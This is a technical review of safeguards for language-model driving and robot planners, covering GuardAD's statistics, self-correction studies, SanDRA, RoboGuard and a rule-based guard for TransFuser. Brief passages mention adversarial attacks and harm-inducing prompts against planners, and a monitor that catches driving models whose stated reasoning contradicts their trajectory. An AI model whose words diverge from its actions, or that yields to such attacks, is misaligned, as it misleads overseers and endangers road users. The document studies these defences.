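The success rate can't show how many collisions GuardAD prevented, either, because a route can also fail when the car runs a red light or never arrives. The GuardAD paper illustrates the test with one route on which the unguarded car made a wrong right turn and the guarded car avoided a collision. The guarded car went straight ahead according to the text, but stopped according to the figure's caption. It may have done both at different moments.

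### Twenty recordings of a pedestrian

The laboratory study used one kind of emergency, in which a pedestrian suddenly runs into the car's lane. An experienced driver operated a vehicle connected to a CARLA simulation, so the pedestrian was simulated. The team recorded what the driver saw, then gave the recordings to DriveLM with and without GuardAD.

| | Collisions in 20 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
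| Human driver | 7 | 35% |
| DriveLM | 13 | 65% |
| DriveLM with GuardAD | 8 | 40% |

The difference between 13 and 8 collisions could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.2 if we treat the trials as independent. A paired test is more appropriate because both versions apparently received the same 20 recordings. That test gives a p-value of 0.06 even in the best case, where GuardAD prevented five collisions and caused none.

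The scoring method is a bigger problem than the sample size. The models never controlled the car. The team counted a collision if neither DriveLM answered "stop" nor GuardAD triggered a stop in the 2.5 seconds before the collision time. As this rule is worded, adding GuardAD can lower the count but not raise it, because a stop from either source is enough. A safeguard that ordered stops at random would also have lowered the count somewhat.

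The rule also counts a stop as a success even if it came too late. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² takes two seconds to stop, so an answer half a second before the impact would lower the speed but not prevent the collision. The human driver had to press the brake in time, so comparing 40% with 35% is unfair to the human.

The rule is also unclear for the 13 trials in which the human avoided the pedestrian. These recordings contain no collision, so someone had to choose another moment to end the 2.5 seconds. If the driver was already braking, the images would show a slowing car, which might prompt a model to answer "stop". The study shows that GuardAD led to a stop in several recordings where DriveLM alone didn't. This is a more limited result than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that GuardAD substantially reduces collisions and narrows the gap to human performance.

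### Seconds and metres

GuardAD increased the average time per answer by about 30%. On a server with eight A800 graphics processors, the time rose from 1.36 to 1.77 s for DriveLM and from 2.75 to 3.54 s for Dolphins. SafeAuto took about as long, at 1.79 s for DriveLM and 3.49 s for Dolphins.

For Dolphins, the 0.79 s increase in average time is hard to reconcile with the accident results. GuardAD lowered the GPT-judged accident rate by 56.83 points. It can change an answer only by re-querying the model, so it must have re-queried Dolphins in at least 56.83% of cases. If each re-query took as long as the first answer (2.75 s), re-querying alone would add 0.5683 × 2.75 = 1.56 s to the average, about twice the measured increase. Detecting objects, evaluating the rules and calling GPT-4o would add more.

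GuardAD added 0.41 s to DriveLM's time, which is less than full re-queries of the flagged answers would take. The version with a forced cautious action shows that GuardAD flagged at least 35.39% of DriveLM's answers, or 51.11% by Qwen-3's verdicts. If each re-query took the full 1.36 s, this would add between 0.48 and 0.70 s. The measured time is closer to the 0.39 s (0.2852 × 1.36) expected if GuardAD had re-queried only 28.52% of answers, a share equal to the fall in DriveLM's accident rate in percentage points.

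There are several possible explanations:

- The second run may be cheaper than the first. The images don't change and the correction comes at the end of the text, so the program could reuse much of its earlier computation. The second answer may also be shorter. For Dolphins, each re-query would have to cost about half as much as the first answer, even if everything else took no time.
- The team may have measured the times on a sample of scenes with fewer violations. At full cost, both increases correspond to re-querying in about 30% of cases.
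- The measured times may leave out some steps, such as the call to GPT-4o.

The main text doesn't give enough detail to choose between them. Reporting the times for flagged and unflagged answers separately would settle most of the question. It would also be more useful than an average, because a quick answer matters most when the first one was dangerous, and a car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 m every second.

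| | DriveLM | Dolphins |
|---|---|---|
| One answer without a safeguard | 1.36 s, 19 m | 2.75 s, 38 m |
| Average with GuardAD | 1.77 s, 25 m | 3.54 s, 49 m |
| Two answers at full cost | 2.72 s, 38 m | 5.50 s, 76 m |

On average, GuardAD therefore adds about 6 m to the distance the car travels before it starts to brake with DriveLM, and about 11 m with Dolphins. In a flagged case with the full delay, it adds 19 m and 38 m. Two full answers from DriveLM take longer than the 2.5 s window of the laboratory study. In a moving car, the corrected answer could arrive after the collision it was meant to prevent.

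Most of the delay comes from the driving models, and a faster model would give both answers sooner. A forced stop needs no second answer, but the time this saves doesn't affect the accident rates, because the recordings pause until each answer arrives.

### Results under attack

Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues also tested DriveLM on VRU-Accident under three published attacks, which manipulate a model's input to make it fail. Without a safeguard, the attacks raised the GPT-judged accident rate from 64% to 81–83%. With GuardAD, the rate under attack was 51–53%. GuardAD lowered the rate by about as many points as it did without attacks, and it did better than the other three safeguards. But the attacks still raised the accident rate with GuardAD by 15 to 17 points.

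All 15 rates reported under attack, for the unguarded model and the four safeguards, differ from the corresponding rate without an attack by a whole number of percentage points. GuardAD's rate, for example, rises from 35.61% to 50.61%, 50.61% and 52.61%. Separate measurements on 1,000 videos would normally differ in their decimals as well. One innocent explanation is that the team measured each increase on a smaller set of 100 scenes, or rounded it, and then added it to the original rate. In that case, the results are less precise than their two decimal places suggest.

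Second, the text gives GuardAD's average reduction under attack as 23.14 points, but the three reductions in the table are 32.52, 30.52 and 29.52, which average about 30.9. Dividing their sum by four instead of three gives exactly 23.14, so this is probably an arithmetic error. If so, the paper understates GuardAD's benefit under attack.

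## Do language models act on the corrections they are given?

A safeguard that asks the model again relies on it to turn the correction into a better answer. GuardAD's comparison with a forced stop shows that DriveLM often gave a safer second answer, but it doesn't show whether the correction caused the improvement or whether any second attempt would have done as well. Experiments with puzzles, maths problems and household robots can separate these explanations better, because a program can check every answer. For a car, it also matters whether the path changes along with the model's words.

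### Reviewing an answer without outside information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In another version, a program compared each answer with the correct one and sent only the wrong answers back for review.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviewing only wrong answers |
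|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When the models reviewed their own answers without outside information, accuracy fell in every row. On the common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 must have changed about half of its correct answers to wrong ones in the first review. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge which of their answers were wrong. In the notation of the first section, reviewing every answer is a safeguard with f = 1, so the harm h done to good answers matters as much as the correction rate c.

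Some of the apparent benefit of external checkers in the last column is probably luck. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its wrong common-sense answers, but these questions have five options, so random guessing among the untried ones would fix 50% in two attempts. A driving model that chooses from a short list of actions can also arrive at a safe one by elimination.

Huang and colleagues also found that a clearer initial prompt can remove the benefit of self-correction. An earlier team had reported that self-correction raised the score on a writing task from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more clearly in the initial prompt, the model scored 82% at the first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75%. A corrective prompt can likewise seem effective only because it includes a rule that the original question left out, so a fair test of re-querying would give the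 model the rules from the start.

### Is "wrong, try again" enough?

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, paired GPT-4 with checkers that never make a mistake. The four tasks were combining four numbers to make 24, colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours, planning how to stack blocks (Blocksworld), and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic as Blocksworld but disguised wording. GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts at each of 100 problems per task, and its prompt included all its earlier attempts. In a control condition, it received the original question repeatedly with no feedback.

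| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as checker | Exact checker, "wrong" | Exact checker, first error named | No feedback, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

The exact checker helped in every task. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback made little difference, and that GPT-4 succeeded mainly because it had many guesses and the checker could pick out a correct one. The results for three of the tasks fit this conclusion. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, and listing all the errors raised it to 83%. With 100 problems, the rise to 87% is too large to attribute to chance.

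Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic as ordinary Blocksworld but unfamiliar names for the actions, suggests an explanation. Naming the error didn't help there, perhaps because GPT-4 couldn't use a message containing those names. A corrective prompt about a red light is closer to ordinary Blocksworld, since red lights appear in the model's training data. If this reading is correct, GuardAD's approach of naming the hazard is sound. However, its tests lack a control without feedback like the one Stechly and colleagues used.

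### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a checker is exact, the safeguard may re-query the model k times, and each new answer is safe with probability c, independently of the others. The safeguard fails only if all k answers are unsafe, which happens with probability

(1 − c)ᵏ.

For c = 0.6 and k = 3, this is 0.4³, or 6.4%. In theory, even a model that corrects itself only slightly more than half the time becomes quite safe after a few tries.

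The condition without feedback in Stechly and colleagues' study offers a test of this formula, with the success rate for one answer as c.

| Task | One answer | 15 attempts, formula | 15 attempts, measured | 25 attempts, formula | 25 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 72% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 99% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | >99.9% | 68% | >99.9% | 72% |
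| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 64% | 14% |

The formula greatly underestimates the failure rate because scenes differ in difficulty. An average c of 0.6 could mean that the model corrects 90% of its errors in easy scenes and 30% in equally common hard ones. After three re-queries, the failure rate is then (0.1³ + 0.7³) / 2, or 17.2%, rather than the formula's 6.4%. If the model always corrects itself in 60% of scenes and never in the rest, the failure rate stays at 40% for any k. Differences between scenes can only raise the true rate above the formula's.

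A model that always picks the most probable word will repeat its answer if it is given the same prompt again. Drawing words at random adds some variety, but a model that has mistaken a stopped van for a moving one will probably base all its answers on that mistake. Adding the failed answers to the prompt changes the input, but the attempts still aren't independent, because each new prompt contains the earlier answers.

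Time also limits k in a car. If each re-query of DriveLM took as long as the first answer, three re-queries would bring the total to four answers and 5.44 s. A car at 50 km/h travels about 76 m in that time.

An inexact checker sets a minimum failure rate that no number of re-queries can lower. In the made-up example from the first section, the checker missed 40 of 200 unsafe proposals, so the model was never re-queried about them. Each re-query also gives the checker another chance to miss an unsafe answer. At the same rates (d = 0.8 and c = 0.7), unlimited checked re-queries would leave about 53 of the 200 unsafe, even if the checker never rejected a safe second answer.

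When GPT-4 checked plans in Blocksworld, it accepted 18.6% of wrong plans and rejected 15.5% of correct ones. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of being correct, about a quarter of the accepted plans would be wrong, however many attempts the loop allowed. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions. The loop then went on to worse answers, which explains the drop from 16% to 2%.

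### Feedback that nearly gives the answer away

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models can improve when feedback is as good as possible. They gave nine tasks to three Llama models and to Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and any available worked solution, and it explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The solving model then tried again, up to ten times, and could see all earlier attempts and explanations.

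Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target, which was the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback it received. Even the best models stayed 15–25% below the target on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The gap was 3–8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Detailed feedback helped much more here than in most of Stechly and colleagues' tasks. Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of the 30 AIME 2024 problems after ten rounds of detailed feedback, eight problems (26.7 points) more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, the gain was 10.6 points, from 85.9% to 96.5%.

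The 85.9% is surprisingly low, because GPQA questions have four options and a model that never repeated an answer would get all of them right by the fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two initial choices even after repeated feedback that these were wrong. A driving model could likewise keep choosing "keep speed" after being told that it is wrong.

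They then tried to break this habit. Making the choice of words more random from round to round hardly helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those that had already failed helped more but didn't close the gap. Similarly, on DriveLM, SafeAuto removes the rejected options before the model chooses again.

Poor feedback explains only a minority of the failures. When another language model sorted the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved, it attributed 63–100% of them, depending on the task, to Claude's failure to act on clear feedback. Jiang and colleagues found no link between these failures and the model's confidence or its familiarity with the topic, and different models got stuck on different questions. Because the cause is unknown, it is hard to predict which driving models will respond to corrections.

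Corrections should be easier to act on in driving in one respect, because they give more of the answer. The feedback in these experiments did not include the answer, whereas GuardAD's example leaves only stopping or slowing down, and SafeAuto's sentence on BDD-X gives the action. But the driving models in GuardAD's tests are probably much smaller than any of these solvers, and smaller models seem to fix fewer problems. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared a large and a small model on 1,000 flawed responses from real use. Feedback raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. The small model gained more from feedback but still failed almost half the time.

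Huang and colleagues found that models got worse when they reviewed their own work. The large model's 70% doesn't necessarily contradict this, because every response in the 2026 test had a flaw and there were no good answers to spoil. Newer models are clearly better at repairing flawed answers, but this doesn't show that they can identify those answers without help.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have also raised initial accuracy more than they have changed how models respond to feedback. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking began at about 50% on AIME, compared with 20–35% for the other solvers, but it too levelled off below its target. With feedback, however, both versions of Claude reached nearly perfect scores on five-digit multiplication. The gap may have shrunk further since Claude 3.7 came out in early 2025. Current frontier models probably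 make few mistakes on these problems, so measuring their gap would require harder ones.

### Robots that learn which rule they broke

Household robots are a closer comparison, because the feedback concerns a forbidden action. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) translated rules such as "don't go to the kitchen before the bathroom" into linear temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. GPT-4 plans the robot's actions, and a program blocks any action that breaks a rule. A language model then writes an explanation, and GPT-4 chooses again with this explanation in its prompt.

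In simulated homes, with the safeguard and rules that experts had verified, no run broke a rule and 98% completed the task. When GPT-4 had the same rules in its prompt but no safeguard, only 54–62% of runs were safe. The difference comes from the program blocking every forbidden action. Given correct rules and accurate information about the home, the robot would be just as safe if GPT-4 ignored every explanation the program sent.

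If the explanations help, the share of completed tasks must rise. Yang and colleagues argue that if the safeguard only blocks an action, the model is likely to propose a similar one again because its prompt hasn't changed. This is plausible, but their main results don't include a version that blocks without explaining, so we can't tell how much of the 98% is due to the explanations.

Their examples show how literally GPT-4 took the messages. In one, it tried to enter the bathroom and was told to visit the living room first. It then chose the living room, which broke another rule because it had to visit the bedroom before that. The program blocked this too, and GPT-4 chose the bedroom. GuardAD doesn't test the second answer, so in the same position it would have let the robot enter the living room.

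In another task, a robot had to deliver a book while following ten rules. When GPT-4 tried to finish too early, the correction message mentioned a television and some mail but left out a statue that the robot also had to visit. GPT-4 dealt with the mail and the television, then tried to finish again. It had followed the correction exactly, and its new plan left out the statue because the message did.

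RoboGuard never asks the planner to try again, so its results show the effect of blocking alone. The system, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), uses GPT-4o to turn general principles, such as not harming anyone, into specific rules for the objects on a robot's map. If the planner proposes a plan that breaks a rule, RoboGuard replaces it with one that follows the rules. On prompts designed to make the planner cause harm, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all the harmless tasks.

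RoboGuard also illustrates how flaws in the checker limit how far failures can be reduced. It enforces its rules exactly, so Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the rules. When they stopped GPT-4o from reasoning step by step about the rules, the share of successful attacks in one environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. In Safety Chip's tests, using translated rules that no expert had verified lowered the share of safe runs from 100% to 84% in one set of tasks and to 94% in the other.

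These robots can usually stand still safely while the planner runs, but a car on a motorway can't, so the same blocking rule could be much less safe on the road.

### Whether the path follows the text

In all these experiments, the model's text is the action or determines it. Other driving models produce text and a trajectory separately enough that one can change without the other. SafeAuto's unchanged control errors on BDD-X hint at this, and several 2026 studies tested for it directly by editing a model's reasoning and measuring how far the trajectory moved.

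Manalu and colleagues changed the decision in a model's written reasoning (from "nudge left" to "nudge right", for example) and had the model generate a trajectory from the edited text. Since any rewording can shift a path slightly, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. The table gives the average distance between the original and the new path. For scale, the last column shows the effect of blanking the camera images.

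| Model and dataset | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Reasoning deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.20 m | 0.01 m | 0.45 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.02 m | 0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.26 m | 0.11 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

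Removing the reasoning from AutoVLA and ORION affected their driving more than changing its content did. This is surprising for AutoVLA, whose path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. The text and the path probably agree because both follow from the same images and instructions, without the text having much influence on the path. Agreement between a model's text and its driving is therefore poor evidence that correcting the text will correct the driving. *VLADriveBench* (2026) came to the same conclusion about ORION.

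Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to a changed decision, but a shift of 0.64 m is still small. At the end of the path, the average shift was 2.1 m. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² stops after about 17 m. If it drives on instead, it covers 64 m over the model's 6.4 s horizon, which is 47 m farther. The averages include many scenes in which the edit changed only the sideways direction, where a metre or two may be enough. Separate figures for edits that called for braking would be more useful.

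Studies disagree about whether Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning influences its actions. *VLADriveBench* found that it does, although the two often don't match. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no measurable influence. It inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, and the trajectories were nearly identical as long as the model had either the images or the car's past motion. Scale may explain part of the conflict, since paths that differ by half a metre look nearly identical on a plot. Both results are a problem for a safeguard that needs the car to brake.

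A corrective prompt may influence the model more than edited reasoning does, because it is part of the question. However, *CausalDriveBench* argues that a new premise given to the model affects the trajectory only through the same ineffective reasoning. To settle this, researchers would have to add "stop for the red light" to the question and measure where the car goes.

Training can make a model's actions match its stated reasoning more closely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports that training for accurate trajectories alone didn't ensure consistent reasoning, while a model trained for consistency achieved it but had about 5% more trajectory error. *dVLM-AD* (2025) reports better consistency from a model that generates its text by diffusion, refining it over several steps instead of writing word by word. A safeguard that has to leave the model unchanged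 can't use either method.

Such a safeguard can at least check whether the trajectory matches the text. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo-1.5 by hand. A third of the reasoning texts were unreliable, mostly because they described the scene wrongly. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 were contradicted by the trajectory. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched the text.

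Yu and colleagues also built an automatic monitor that compares the stated manoeuvre with the path relative to the lane. It caught most of the unsafe mismatches but raised many false alarms. After a re-query, a monitor like this could detect a model that writes "slowing to a stop" but keeps driving. Testing the new trajectory directly against the rules would be safer, because it would also catch a path that matches a bad decision.

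## Safeguards that select or replace the action instead of asking again

A language model may not act on a correction, so some safeguards select or replace the action themselves after a failed check. SanDRA masks actions that fail and uses the model's own ranking to choose among the rest. A safety guard published in August 2026 replaces an unsafe throttle, brake or steering command with the nearest value its rules allow.

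### SanDRA: from words to formulas

For each decision, SanDRA describes the road and nearby vehicles in text and asks the language model for its three best pairs of one speed action and one lane action. There are four speed actions and three lane actions, so there are at most 12 pairs. The prompt omits options that the road layout rules out, such as changing left when there is no left lane.

A phrase like "slow down" is too vague to verify, so Lin and colleagues defined each action in linear temporal logic, the formal language that Safety Chip uses for household robots. In the formulas below, G means "at every step until the planning horizon" (the end of the period under test), F means "at some step", and a is the car's acceleration in m/s².

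| Action | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | G(−0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.2) | The speed hardly changes |
| Accelerate | G(a > 0.2) | The car speeds up throughout |
| Decelerate | G(a < −0.2) | The car slows down throughout |
| Stop | FG(standstill) | The car comes to a stop and stays there |
| Follow lane | G(in current lane) | The car never leaves its lane |
| Change left | FG(in left lane) | The car reaches the left lane and stays in it |

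SanDRA joins the speed formula and the lane formula with "and", and it can add formulas for traffic rules. Lin and colleagues tested three rules from German law: keep a safe distance, don't brake abruptly without a reason, and obey the speed limit. None covers traffic lights, so in these tests an action could pass the check and still take the car through a red light. The method would also allow a rule about red lights, since other researchers have already written German junction rules as formulas.

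### Why an empty reachable set rules an action out

Reachability analysis computes every state (position and speed) that the car could reach at each future step from its current state, using any controls it is physically capable of. SanDRA then deletes the states that overlap with the predicted position of another road user and those that break the formula. If no states are left at some step, the car cannot carry out the action without colliding or breaking the formula.

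Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s, 20 m behind a broken-down van, and can brake or accelerate at up to 6 m/s². "Accelerate" requires at least 0.2 m/s², so after two seconds the car has covered at least 20.4 m. Every state then overlaps with the van, so the reachable set is empty and SanDRA rejects the action. "Decelerate" passes the check because the car can avoid the van. If it brakes at 3 m/s², for example, it is 3.5 m short of the van after three seconds.

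Computing the exact set is usually infeasible, so SanDRA computes a larger one that contains it. It treats the car as a point with limited acceleration, which can move in ways a real car can't. If the larger set is empty, the exact set is too, so the rejection is conclusive as long as the predictions about other road users are right. If the larger set isn't empty, the exact set may still be, because the larger set may contain only states that no real car could reach. Lin and colleagues call an action with a non-empty set "verified as safe", but the check has only failed to rule it out. A trajectory planner still has to find a drivable path inside the set.

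Whether an action passes the check also depends on the time horizon. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a car was approaching a German junction at 7.7 m/s, and the user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane. Because of the vehicle ahead, the reachable set for this action became empty, but only at step 24 of 25, after 2.4 seconds. With a two-second horizon, SanDRA would have accepted the action. The second choice, moving right at constant speed, also failed. The third, slowing down in the current lane, passed, and a planner found a trajectory for it.

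When Lin and colleagues added the three traffic rules, even the third choice failed. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, and the rules forbid abrupt braking unless there is a reason for it. SanDRA then used its fallback action, a fail-safe trajectory that brought the car to a standstill.

### What SanDRA guarantees

SanDRA computes the fail-safe trajectory in parallel with the language model. The trajectory must end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as following the car ahead under a cruise controller that has been proven correct. A car that has a fail-safe trajectory accepts a new plan only if the plan comes with its own fail-safe trajectory. Otherwise it follows the one it already has. By induction, it always has a safe trajectory to follow, even if the language model hallucinates or doesn't answer in time.

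This is a stronger guarantee than most fallback actions offer. The 2023 failsafe did not account for the car behind. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that also verifies its recovery trajectories, but its last resort is braking that doesn't have to pass the same check.

The guarantee holds only if the car starts with a fail-safe trajectory, its sensors report other road users correctly, it moves as the model of its dynamics predicts, and other road users stay within the behaviour the prediction allows. SanDRA can use either the most likely trajectory of each vehicle or a set-based prediction, which covers every position the vehicle could reach. Only the set-based prediction supports the guarantee, but the predicted sets grow quickly over time. A car that accelerates at 12 m/s², the limit in Lin and colleagues' tests, could be 15 m farther ahead than expected after 1.6 seconds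 and 54 m after three. This may be why their simulator tests used a horizon of three seconds for the most likely trajectories but only 1.6 seconds for the sets.

A short horizon makes the fail-safe trajectory essential. In the example with the van, a car that accelerates at 0.2 m/s² covers 16.3 m in 1.6 seconds, so "accelerate" would pass the check. By then the car would be 3.7 m from the van and need 8.9 m to stop, so it would collide unless a fail-safe trajectory had taken over earlier.

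### How SanDRA performed

Lin and colleagues first tested the check in open loop on 800 recorded urban scenes, without the traffic rules. When they varied the driving style in the prompt, at least one of GPT-4o's three choices passed in 99.8% of scenes on average. Across their tests, the first choice passed in 74% to 92% of cases, depending on the type of action, and at least one of the three passed in 97% to 99%.

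For every type of action, when the first choice failed, one of the next two passed about 86% to 89% of the time. With re-querying, DriveLM's correction rate in GuardAD's test was between 44% and 81%, as judged by GPT-4o. The scenes, models and definitions of safety differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they show that a model's own lower-ranked choices can supply an acceptable action without a second query.

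The contribution of the language model's ranking is less clear. Most of these scenes show ordinary driving, where three actions picked at random might often include one that passes. Lin and colleagues didn't report a comparison with random selection. They found that checking all 12 pairs took less time than querying the language model, so a safeguard could test every action before the query and offer the model only those that passed.

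The check took 0.033 s on average, compared with 5.56 s for an answer from GPT-4o and 0.67 s for one from a small local model.

In HighwayEnv, Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, a language-model driver with a memory of past situations and a reflection step. The table shows the share of runs without a collision, out of 30 in each traffic setting.

| System | 4 lanes, lighter traffic | 4 lanes, dense traffic | 5 lanes, dense traffic | Steps using the fallback action |
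|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | – |
| SanDRA, most likely trajectories | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 7% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4–8% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 26–27% |

When SanDRA checked actions against only the most likely trajectories of other vehicles, without traffic rules, it had more collisions than DiLu in lighter traffic, so a formal check against a single predicted future may not help. With set-based prediction, it had no collisions in 90 runs. Without the traffic rules, the car used the fallback action in only 4–8% of steps, so it mostly followed actions the language model had proposed.

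The absence of collisions is encouraging, but it doesn't test the safety guarantee. The simulator has no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin and colleagues replaced the fail-safe trajectory assumed in the safety argument with a harder version of the simulator's "slower" command. Each run also lasted only six seconds (30 steps of 0.2 seconds), and the three repetitions in each setting started from the same ten scenes.

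Adding the traffic rules to the set-based version shortened the average distance in lighter traffic from 113.6 to 85.6 m. Lin and colleagues explain that the simulator often placed the car too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake first. This braking would matter less over a longer drive. Even with this addition, the car obeyed all three rules in only about 20 of 30 steps, compared with 8 to 12 for DiLu.

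### A guard for a driver that isn't a language model

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested their guard on TransFuser v6 (TFv6), a driving model that combines camera, laser-scanner and radar data and outputs a path and a target speed. TFv6 learned by imitation. It contains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but it isn't a language model. It has no text input, so it can't be queried again with a corrective prompt.

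The guard needs no retraining, but it isn't strictly model-agnostic because it uses the driving system's detected objects, overhead map of the scene and planned waypoints, along with radar data. A driving language model that returns only a sentence would need a separate perception system to supply these inputs.

TFv6's command consists of steering s and a value u, which is throttle minus brake, so u = 1 is full throttle and u = −1 is full braking. Each of the guard's five rules limits either s or u.

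| Rule | Limits | When it restricts the command |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | u | An obstacle is on the planned path and too close |
| Speed limit | u | The car is too fast for an urban road |
| Red light | u | The car can no longer safely continue through the junction |
| Pedestrian | u | A pedestrian is in front of the car or about to be |
| Steering | s | The steering is too sharp for the speed |

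The collision rule checks for obstacles only in a zone around TFv6's planned path. A fixed zone in front of the car would also include parked cars at the kerb and oncoming traffic on bends, causing needless braking. If the waypoints show that TFv6 is steering around an obstacle, the rule narrows its zone so that the car can pass.

The other rules for u compare the car's speed with the highest speed from which it could still stop in time, which is √(2bd) for braking rate b and distance d to the hazard. If a stop line is 15 m away and the car can brake at 4 m/s², this speed is about 11 m/s, so a car travelling at 13 m/s is 2 m/s too fast. The guard divides this excess by a constant to get a limit on the command. With a constant of 5 m/s (an invented value), the limit is u ≤ −0.4, or at least 40% braking. The red-light rule also sets a milder limit when the detection is less certain, which SafeAuto's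 true-or-false facts don't allow.

The steering limit shrinks with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed cuts the limit to a quarter, until it reaches a fixed minimum.

The guard then replaces the proposed command with the closest one that respects all the limits. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem, but each rule limits only one value, so the solution is to set any value that breaks its strictest limit to that limit. If TFv6 proposes u = 0.6 and s = 0.1 in the red-light example, the guard executes u = −0.4 and leaves the steering at 0.1.

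### How far behind is safe

The collision rule is based on a formula from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The formula gives the smallest distance at which a car can avoid hitting the car ahead, even if that car brakes suddenly.

Suppose the rear car drives at speed v and the front car at speed w. The rear car has a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at rate b, while the front car brakes at a higher rate B from the start.

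The distances follow from basic mechanics:

- During the response time, the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches the speed v + aρ.
- A car that brakes at rate b from a speed V covers V²/(2b) before it stops, so the rear car needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b).
- The front car covers w²/(2B).

It is enough to compare the positions in which the cars come to rest. Once both cars have the same speed, the front car is the slower one from then on, because it brakes harder, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. For the rear car to stop in time, the initial gap must be at least

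d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative.

For a rear car at 20 m/s and a front car at 15 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s², the formula gives

d = 10 + 0.25 + 441/8 − 225/16 ≈ 51.3 m.

The guard's version leaves out the acceleration and gives 45.9 m, about 5 m less. The omission is partly justified because the guard blocks the throttle when an obstacle on the path isn't clearly moving away. SanDRA's safe-distance rule also leaves out the acceleration.

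The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. To rule this out completely, the rear car would have to assume that the front car could stop instantly, which would raise the distance to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that such extreme caution would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. A guarantee based on the formula therefore depends on a judgement about which behaviour a car may ignore.

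### Fewer collisions and more delays

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 200 short routes with rare hazards. The routes form 100 pairs, each with the same hazard shown once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. They ran each version of the driver three times on every route. The driving score measures progress along the route with deductions for violations, and the success rate is the share of routes completed cleanly.

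| | TFv6 | TFv6 with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, familiar objects | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Driving score, familiar objects | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Success rate, unfamiliar objects | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score, unfamiliar objects | 79.5 | 80.0 |

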